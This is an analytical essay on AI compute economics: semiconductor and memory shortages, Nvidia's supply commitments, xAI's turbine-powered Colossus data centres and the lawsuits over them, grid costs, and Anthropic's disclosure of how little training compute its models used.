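In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel had to answer the objection that someone ought to pay for more machines because the returns are so high. His interviewer had calculated that about $6 billion spent on a fab yields a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year for as long as it runs.

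A fab takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built data centres in eight months. Adding capacity is also slow at much less advanced steps, such as making substrates. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, has agreed to more than triple the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia. Production will start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all the new capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement.

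Suppliers are also cautious, because whoever builds a fab is left with it if demand falls. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building. Patel says each company in the chain orders a little less than its customer asks for, so the forecast shrinks on its way to the companies that need the most time to expand.

Most of the profits also go to labs and Nvidia rather than to the suppliers that need to expand. Zeiss, for example, would have to train more people to make mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand of its staff do this work. He thinks $10 billion would persuade Zeiss to expand faster, but every other supplier that limits production would need a similar offer, and he doesn't expect anyone to do this before 2029. Supply does respond in the meantime. According to Patel, Zeiss didn't think in early 2026 that it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year,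 but by August it did.

Chip makers could also return to older fabs that don't depend on EUV. Patel accepts that this may happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects poor results because large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than inside one. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some open-weight models about 20 times as fast as its earlier Hopper chips. That example partly weakens his argument, because TSMC makes both on the same generation of process. Most of the improvement must have come from better design, and designers could apply some of those design improvements to chips from older fabs.

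### The memory shortage

Memory ran short in 2026 because few companies had built new fabs by the time demand took off. An AI model keeps a working record of the text it is processing, and the record grows as the text gets longer. Models that reason at length or work on a task for hours therefore need much more memory than the chatbots of 2023 did.

HBM is made from the same kind of wafer as the ordinary memory in phones and computers, but a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data. Each gigabyte of HBM displaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory. By March 2026 the price of ordinary memory had roughly tripled, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, according to Patel. This adds about $100 to Apple's cost for each iPhone with 12 gigabytes.

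Makers of cheap phones suffer more, because memory makes up more of their costs and they seldom have long-term contracts. Patel's analysts saw Xiaomi and Oppo halve production of their cheaper phones. His firm forecast that worldwide smartphone sales would drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. It also estimated that memory would account for about 30 per cent of the largest technology companies' capital expenditure that year. New fabs won't help much until late 2027 or 2028.

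The shortage has made the three memory makers very profitable. They have raised their prices very quickly, even though they compete with each other. TSMC, which has few real rivals, has raised its prices slowly, and Patel says that ASML, which has a monopoly, has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved. In this case, the shortage is a better explanation of who profits than the HHI is. ASML and TSMC may be holding back because they have few customers, who would remember a large price rise. It would also give those customers a reason to fund a competitor, however long that took.

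### Who gets the chips

When a supplier doesn't raise its price enough to balance supply and demand, it has to decide which customers to serve. TSMC favours those who order early and can't back out. Patel says Nvidia placed orders it couldn't cancel or return, sometimes with a deposit, well before Google and Amazon did. His interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have around 70 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027.

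Google was late in asking TSMC for more TPUs. It asked several times in the second half of 2025, and TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. Even Google, one of the richest companies in the world, couldn't pay to move to the front of the queue. Patel pieced this together from orders and construction data, so the details may be off.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have since grown sharply. In March 2026, Patel put its long-term contracts at $90 billion. By August it had committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory alone, including through a supply agreement with SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Its supply commitments then rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*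 (2026), which cites Nvidia's November filing. Nvidia's cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate, or less time if sales keep growing.

Nvidia's purchase commitments give suppliers the confidence to expand, which eventually makes more capacity available to everyone. Until that capacity is built, the commitments shut out competitors. A start-up with a better chip would need capacity from TSMC and the memory makers that Nvidia has already reserved, and no start-up can promise them hundreds of billions of dollars in return.

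### Nvidia's share and margins

Nvidia sells about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, according to an analysts' estimate for 2025 that Akimitsu cites. This is probably a share of revenue, or of chips sold on the open market. Nvidia's share of computing power must have been below 80 per cent, because Google alone owned TPUs equivalent to about 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, a fifth of all the AI computing power that chip companies had sold by then.

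Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so it spent about $25 to supply each $100 of products. After research and other operating expenses, it had $67 left.

Nvidia's suppliers are starting to take a larger share of its revenue. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent next quarter, which means its costs would rise by about 13 per cent relative to sales. Shilov (2026) also reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to change its pricing for the following fiscal year. Memory is the most likely cause of the higher costs. If Nvidia passes the increase on, the labs and their cloud companies will also pay for the memory shortage.

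Nvidia's sales are becoming less dependent on the hyperscalers. According to secwatch.observer's summary, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, while neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. Sales to the second group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to the hyperscalers grew by about 70 per cent. Patel's interviewer suggested that Nvidia supplies many small clouds so that no single customer becomes too powerful. This spreads ownership of the chips but may do little to spread their use, because many neoclouds rent their chips to OpenAI or Anthropic.

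### TPUs and Trainium

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the most important alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft also design accelerators but produce far fewer. TPU shipments, measured by computing power, doubled in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter's growth may not reflect the longer trend, because deliveries bunch up when a new generation arrives.

Nvidia has lost little ground outside the largest companies. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in research papers and finds Nvidia still far ahead, although mentions of AMD rose from 251 to 472 in a year. Most researchers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it to use others. A lab that spends billions on compute can afford engineers to do that, and Anthropic already runs its models on chips from all three companies.

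Google's current TPU and Amazon's current Trainium compete with Nvidia's chips but depend on many of the same suppliers. They also use TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, advanced packaging and HBM. As long as these are scarce, making an extra TPU mostly means making one fewer chip for somebody else. Google and Amazon can therefore reduce Nvidia's market share, and perhaps its margin, without adding much to the world's supply of compute or changing the position of TSMC, ASML and the memory makers.

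Whether this widens access depends on who is buying. A large lab gains a second and third source, which helps it negotiate with Nvidia. A small company gains only if the competition brings down rents, and in 2026 they were rising. Google and Amazon gain most, because they avoid much of Nvidia's markup on the chips they use themselves and can offer cheaper compute than a cloud company that has to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia has a reason to supply many competing clouds, whereas a company that owns the chips and the cloud can keep the best capacity for itself.

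So far Google hasn't kept all its TPUs for itself. It sold Anthropic about a million of its newest ones in 2025, and Patel says that people at Google DeepMind thought the sale was insane. By his account, Anthropic saw the shortage coming before Google's managers did, and Google went back to TSMC for more chips once its own Gemini models took off. Google will know what its TPUs are worth when other labs ask to buy them in the next shortage.

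## xAI's Colossus in Memphis and the supply of electricity

An accelerator earns nothing until it has electricity, and American utilities often need years to supply a large new site. Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX bought in early 2026, avoided most of that wait in Memphis, Tennessee, by generating its own electricity with gas turbines on trailers. xAI built one of the world's largest data centres there in little more than a year, but it is still in court over the turbines.

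### Colossus 1

xAI started work on a closed Electrolux factory in April 2024 and finished the first stage in 122 days, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. By 2 September the site had 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts of computing equipment. It reached 340 megawatts in July 2025, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Anthropic now rents all of it.

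Utilities had told Musk's team to expect to wait years for power, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. In May 2025 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was supplying 150 megawatts, and xAI had asked for 150 more. Turbines supplied the rest of the power xAI needed. Aerial photographs showed 35 of them at the site, although its permit covered only 15. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a local group appealed against the permit. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot by six votes to one in December 2025, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline.

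xAI has since taken most of the turbines away. Cleanview counts 12 still there, with about 198 megawatts of capacity, and 119 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers. From satellite images of a second substation, it infers that the grid now supplies 300 megawatts. That may be too high. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), citing the Memphis *Commercial Appeal*, puts MLGW's supply to both of the company's Memphis campuses at under 160 megawatts. If Colossus 1 gets nothing else from the grid, it still needs gas for more than half of its power when it runs at full capacity.

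### Colossus 2

In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of nearly a million square feet in another part of Memphis. The Decoder reported that within six months xAI had installed enough cooling there for about 200 megawatts. Other developers had needed around 15 months to build similar clusters.

To avoid opposition to turbines in Memphis, xAI bought a former power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without an air permit. It sent the electricity to Tennessee over its own lines. In May 2026, Colossus 2 had no utility power.

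Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates how the computing equipment grew. The turbine figures for 2025 come from the NAACP's lawsuit, those for the spring from Cleanview's satellite count, and those for the summer from Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

| Period | Computing equipment | Temporary turbines | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 239 MW | 27 | at least 495 MW |
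| April–May 2026 | 490 MW | about 59 | about 1,300 MW |
| June–July 2026 | 946 MW | 69 | about 1,775 MW |

By the summer the plant had nearly twice as much generating capacity as the computers could use. Cooling takes some of the extra, and the company was still expanding. A site without a grid connection also needs its own spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, because it can't draw on the reserve capacity that grid customers share.

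SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and it ordered another $925 million of turbines for delivery through 2029. The two deals equal about 8 per cent of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 had cost by June.

Batteries help with sudden changes in demand, which are large when hundreds of thousands of chips start and stop together. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July shows 720 Megapacks. If each supplies roughly one megawatt, as Cleanview assumes for Colossus 1, they could supply about three-quarters of the June computing load, but only for a few hours.

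### The lawsuits over the turbines

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, arguing that they had built a power station without a permit. The NAACP says the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the alleged emissions have risen as turbines were added, to more than 5,000 tons a year plus 47 tons of formaldehyde. The company says that monitoring shows local air meets federal standards and that it is fitting equipment to clean the exhaust.

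Neighbours complain most about the noise. Gaffney says it sounds like a plane that keeps taking off and never leaves. A $7 million sound wall has done little to muffle it. Residents have brought a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

When the NAACP asked in May for an emergency order to stop the turbines, xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The Justice Department then asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds, and a Pentagon official swore that Grok, xAI's model, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon was defending one of its own suppliers, having given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million the year before. Mississippi's governor also wrote to the court, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in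 Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

Judge Debra Brown's court refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October, and on 30 October she rejected xAI's attempt to have the suit dismissed. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile and temporary. Brown accepted that the regulator had said this, but ruled that its assurance didn't bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the rules Mississippi had adopted. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

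Fines alone would probably not have changed the company's plans. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or $8.6 million a day if each of the 69 turbines counted as one violation. At ordinary prices, 946 megawatts of computing capacity would rent for $26 million to $39 million a day. An order to switch off the turbines would be much more serious.

Mississippi granted a permit in March 2026 for a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Opponents appealed, and the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). SpaceXSI says in its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* that it has agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. The first of them arrived in August 2025, so some could run for almost two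 years under an exemption meant to last one year.

### The grid arrives

On 29 November 2026 Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt line to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility, would give Colossus 2 "almost a gigawatt of additional power". The only supply the TVA has confirmed is the more than 100 megawatts its board approved for MZX Tech in August. The company is to build the lines and transformers itself. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on 1 December that the connection was live, but Musk had written only that the company was "connecting" the site, and Voltgrid News found no confirmation from either utility.

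Epoch AI projects that the site will have 1,531 megawatts of computing equipment in early 2027, more than the permanent turbines and a 100-megawatt connection could run. With the one-gigawatt connection Musk describes, the company could expand and still retire the temporary turbines on time. Otherwise it would have to delay the expansion or the retirement, or find more power elsewhere. It has ordered five much larger turbines from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan, with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

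### What a gigawatt's electricity costs

Suppose a data centre draws one gigawatt all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour.

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million megawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours

8.76 million × $60 = $526 million

The computing capacity would rent for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so electricity would cost about 4 to 5 per cent of the rent. If on-site gas cost twice as much as grid power, the extra $526 million a year would equal two or three weeks' rent.

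An aluminium smelter, by contrast, uses about 14 megawatt-hours to make a tonne of metal. If the metal sells for $3,000, the smelter takes in about $210 per megawatt-hour, which also has to cover ore and wages. The data centre takes in $1,140 to $1,710 per megawatt-hour. An electricity price of $200 per megawatt-hour would close the smelter but hardly change the data centre's plans.

Delaying a data centre costs far more than powering it. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt site a month earlier is worth $830 million to $1 billion, enough to pay for more than a year and a half of its electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. This explains why xAI accepted an inefficient plant and a lawsuit.

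Labs and cloud companies can't always get power sooner by outbidding others, because a regulated utility charges set rates and generally can't sell a place in the queue for grid connections to the highest bidder. Higher bids help only where sellers are free to accept them, as with turbines or sites that already have a connection.

### Why new supply takes years

A company that wants to connect a power station to an American grid has to apply to the grid's operator, which studies whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and what the applicant must pay to upgrade them. Thousands of applicants are in the queue, and when one drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from application to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed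 in 2008.

Data centres apply separately for grid connections, usually to the local utility, but they depend on the same lines and power stations. A new long-distance transmission line often takes a decade, mostly because it crosses many owners' land and needs permits from several authorities.

Gas turbines are also scarce. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make most of the large ones, and by the end of 2025 GE Vernova had sold nearly all its production through 2028. Patel says people have been buying turbines just to resell them. Small mobile turbines are easier to get, which is why xAI used them, but one customer can take a large part of the supply. Cleanview reports that xAI accounts for 67 per cent of the order book of Solaris, the company from which xAI rents most of its turbines.

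This is good evidence for the third step of the argument about compute and power, that early buyers shut out later ones. Many of the turbines will already be taken when a developer tries to copy xAI in 2027. Early buyers' advantage should shrink as manufacturers expand, though manufacturers have been cautious since a boom in gas power collapsed in the early 2000s.

### Other ways round the queue

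Some developers have turned to closed nuclear plants, which still have their grid connections. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had shut down in 2019, and Google made a similar deal for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. These two reactors and Palisades in Michigan, which its owner is restarting for other customers, have about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. Few other closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart. New reactors will take longer. The TVA recently received the first federal construction permit for a small modular reactor but has "not yet decided" whether to build it, according to *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026).

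Bitcoin miners also have large grid connections, and AI companies can pay much more for them than mining earns. TeraWulf mined bitcoin at Lake Mariner before it began building data centers there for Fluidstack and Anthropic. Converting a site takes time because AI servers need better cooling and a steadier power supply than mining machines, which can sit in simple sheds and stop whenever power is expensive.

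The cheapest way round the queue may be for data centres to use less power when demand is highest. Grids are built to meet demand on a few very hot or very cold days, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent, the equivalent of 22 hours at full load. For a one-gigawatt data centre, the lost computing would be worth $25 million to $38 million a year at the usual rent.

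A site with batteries may be able to leave the grid without losing any computing. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) suggests that Colossus 2 could do so for four hours whenever the TVA asked. The Duke estimate is optimistic, however, because it compares total supply with total demand and does not account for overloaded local lines, which can cause a shortage around a data centre even when the wider grid has plenty of power.

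### How data centres raise other people's bills

PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. It serves about 67 million people and the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia. Its customers pay power stations for electricity and also for a commitment to be available when demand is highest. This commitment is called capacity, and PJM sets its price in an auction.

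PJM forecasts the peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve. The owners of power stations then offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every owner whose offer is accepted receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. When supply is tight, a small rise in forecast demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including capacity from power stations built decades ago.

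| Year from June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |

The last two prices would have been higher without a cap that PJM agreed on with Pennsylvania's governor. Even at the capped price, the auction held in December 2025 for 2027/28 fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the capacity PJM wanted.

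A household that uses 2 kilowatts at peak demand would pay about $21 a year for capacity at the first price and $243 at the last. Actual increases have varied, because some utilities own power stations and others bought electricity in advance. At the last price, a one-gigawatt data centre would pay about $122 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what its computing capacity rents for.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reran the auctions with existing and forecast data centres left out. It concluded that data centres accounted for $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total over the last three auctions, or 49 per cent. The cost attributed to them fell from $9.3 billion in the first of these auctions to $6.5 billion in the last, partly because the cap limited how far extra demand could raise the price.

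The Data Center Coalition, which represents the companies, replies that its members pay the full cost of their own service and that other things also raised prices. It is right about the other causes. Old power stations closed, the queue delayed new ones, and PJM began to count some plants as less reliable. When the most expensive offer sets the price, the monitor's method would also assign a large cost to any other big group of users, such as everyone with air conditioning. But data centres, unlike air conditioning, account for most of the growth in PJM's forecast demand. The companies can pay all their own charges and still raise other customers' bills, because those customers also pay the higher auction price.

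Some utilities now charge data centres more. The TVA began raising its rate for them on 1 October 2026, by about 10 per cent over three years, according to Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026). Electricity is 7 per cent of a data centre's yearly cost, so this adds about 0.7 per cent to the total. SpaceX has also offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for Colossus 3, a 6-gigawatt project planned in Arizona. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that is little more than 1 per cent of the cost of building it. Charges of this size protect other customers but give developers little reason to build less.

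### Federal rules and local bans

In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to take charge of connecting new users that draw more than 20 megawatts. He asked for a decision by the end of April 2026 and wanted faster treatment for users that bring their own power stations or agree to cut their use. States objected that connecting customers had always been their job. In December 2025 FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centres that connect next to a power station. Such rules can shorten the paperwork, but the lines and generators still have to be built.

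In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency finalised a rule that, according to *Primary documents*, closed the "nonroad engine" loophole, under which companies had treated large trailer-mounted turbines like portable generators. That June, however, the same administration went to court to protect xAI's turbines.

Much of the resistance is local. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that communities blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Patel complained in August 2026 that New York was banning data centres, that Texas had moratoriums, and that Ohio was trying to make developers pay the property taxes of everyone living nearby. He mentioned these in passing, without details, but expects such measures to reduce supply and raise costs.

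A state ban on new data centers usually sends developers to another state, as xAI's move from Memphis to Southaven showed on a small scale. Such bans would limit construction nationally only if the states with spare power and land also adopted them. Companies that already have approved sites would then gain, because competitors could not build new ones.

### Will electricity stop the growth?

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Gaffney puts their current share of American electricity at 4 to 5 per cent, and cites a projection of 9 to 17 per cent in 2030 from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. That range is wide enough to call for caution. Developers often apply to several utilities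 for the same project, so nobody knows how many of the requests for power are real.

In March 2026 Patel argued that power would not stop growth in the United States, since developers can combine many kinds of generator and can afford them, but Gaffney writes that power "has become the constraint". Colossus 2 mostly supports Patel's view. A company with enough money went from an empty warehouse to 946 megawatts of computing equipment in about 15 months, with no utility power for most of that time.

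The whole industry seems less likely to be able to do the same. Patel forecasts that the world will add 150 gigawatts of AI computing from 2026 to 2028. If that equipment ran at two-thirds of its capacity on average, it would use about 880 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice what all the world's data centres used in 2024. Added to that 2024 use, it would exceed the International Energy Agency's projection for 2030 two years early. Either the agency's projection is much too low, which is possible because it predates most of the recent spending, or the 150 gigawatts will take longer to add than Patel forecasts.

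SpaceX's own plans raise the same doubt. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, who work at Patel's firm, report in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (2026) that Musk "conservatively" aims to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, and they think he can do it. If SpaceX powered 6 gigawatts the way it powered Colossus 2, with nearly two gigawatts of generating capacity for each gigawatt of computing equipment, it would need more than 11 gigawatts of turbines. That is over six times the Southaven fleet, and turbine manufacturers have already sold most of their output.

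Patel is probably right for 2026 and much of 2027, when most new sites will use turbines and connections that developers have already secured. After that, growth depends more on large turbines, transmission lines and local consent, and extra money takes time to speed these up. Electricity would still be a small part of a lab's costs, but companies that had secured it early could charge others a lot for access. SpaceX can charge high rents for short-notice capacity largely because its data centres were working while its customers were still waiting for theirs.

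## Anthropic's disclosure of how little compute its models needed

The training run that produces a finished model uses surprisingly little of the computing capacity that labs spend heavily to secure. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, and that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

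A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million to $200 million at rental prices from late 2025 and early 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, all the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could have finished it in three days. Many companies and most governments could raise that much money, so if training runs were the only cost, the second step of the argument about compute and power would fail.

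### Which models the statement covers

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that labs use it to set common limits on their progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its prediction error. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses and argued that loss was a poor basis for such limits.

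Anthropic also had a policy reason to talk about FLOP. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026) points out that AI laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, and the disclosure helps its case.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The models below that level would then include the later Opus 4 versions, which were at the frontier when they came out. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $420 million to $590 million at the same rents.

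Prices give some support to this reading. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Training a model that size on the same text would take about five times the compute, so Mythos would be over the 10^26 FLOP threshold if its predecessor had used more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But a lab can also charge more simply because a model is better.

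According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, if research keeps getting more productive. The 2026 models don't establish this forecast.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. But a total for one model would normally leave out failed runs and earlier experiments, as did the low figure that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published for one of its models.

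### Where the rest of the compute goes

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and development. The final training runs of released models took a minority of the $5 billion, and most of the rest paid for experiments and models that OpenAI didn't release.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that its models needed only a small share of its compute spending. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and almost $19 billion in the first nine months. Ten models that each used the full 10^26 FLOP would have cost $1.4 billion to $2 billion, at most about a tenth of the nine-month spending. Adding three models of the size Nesov guesses for Fable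 5 would bring the total to just under a fifth.

Much of the $6.5 billion that Anthropic spent on things other than serving customers in the first half of the year went on research. Before a lab commits to a large run, it tests many variations of the method and the data in smaller runs. Reinforcement learning needs its own trials, and Anthropic runs thousands of environments in which models practise. A released model's total includes the reinforcement learning used to train it, but probably not the trials Anthropic ran to work out how to do it.

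In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing some figures on how it uses its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the same shares applied to the whole $6.5 billion, AI-driven research would have cost about $780 million in six months, at least four times as much as a 10^26-operation training run.

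One week is a small sample, and these percentages don't separate final training runs from experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fuller disclosure, which outside auditors would check. It would show how much of a lab's compute is used for serving customers, screening for misuse, research that improves capabilities and other research, and how much is idle. Experiments and final training runs would still be in the same category, since both make models more capable.

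Labs can move chips between these uses. In *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a podcast interview, Anthropic's finance chief says the company develops models, speeds up its own work and serves customers on the same three kinds of chip, which he says took years to make possible. A lab with many chips can therefore run a final training job whenever its researchers are ready, then return the chips to serving customers or running experiments.

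Kaplan's two claims are compatible because a training run takes little compute for a lab that already knows the method, while finding the method takes a great deal. A competitor that learned the method some other way could avoid using most of that compute.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP using its 2026 methods. It then uses the scaling law for its 2025 methods to calculate that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well. The new methods are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient.

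Outsiders seldom have a lab's scaling laws, so they estimate efficiency by comparing finished models. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so models released far apart may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models on one scale by treating each score as the result of a model's capability and a test's difficulty, and estimating both from many results at once. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

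Other estimates differ widely. An earlier study led by Ho found about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, counting only pretraining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It fitted a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute at the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for poor methods with a lot of compute, and matching an inefficient model with less compute is easier than improving on the best method.

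Kaplan's disclosure affects all such estimates, because outsiders have to guess how much compute closed labs use. If they overestimate a new model's compute threefold, they underestimate the efficiency of its methods by the same factor.

Whether algorithms "dominate" also depends on how fast training compute is growing. If methods improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, the combined gain is 24-fold, and methods account for 56 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 / ln 24). *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 per cent. Methods would account for a larger share at Anthropic if its training runs have grown more slowly than fourfold a year, as the disclosure suggests.

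### How far behind is a lab with a tenth of the compute?

Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, everyone's training compute grows fourfold a year, and new methods spread immediately. Multiplying a lab's compute by the efficiency of its methods gives its effective compute, which grows 24-fold a year for both labs. The follower matches the leader's present model after T years, when

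24^T = 10

T = ln 10 / ln 24 ≈ 0.72 years

A tenfold lead in compute therefore puts a developer less than nine months ahead. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress doesn't change this estimate much. The lag would be 11 months if methods improved threefold a year and 5 months if they improved 60-fold. If nobody could get more chips, so that training compute stayed fixed, and methods improved sixfold a year, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up.

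Secrecy adds to the lag. If the follower learns each method d years after the leader, it also has to make up for d years of progress.

24^T = 10 × 6^d

T = (ln 10 + d × ln 6) / ln 24

A delay of six months raises the lag to one year, and a delay of a year raises it to 1.29 years. By this calculation, keeping methods secret for a year has the same effect as having six times the compute.

Under the formula, every method eventually reaches the follower. If none did, the follower would have to find its own methods with fewer chips for experiments. Suppose its methods improved fourfold a year while the leader's improved sixfold. The lag would start at 0.72 years and grow by about a month and a half every year, so a lead in research compute would last, unlike a lead in training compute.

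Labs treat their methods as a competitive asset. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which could remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

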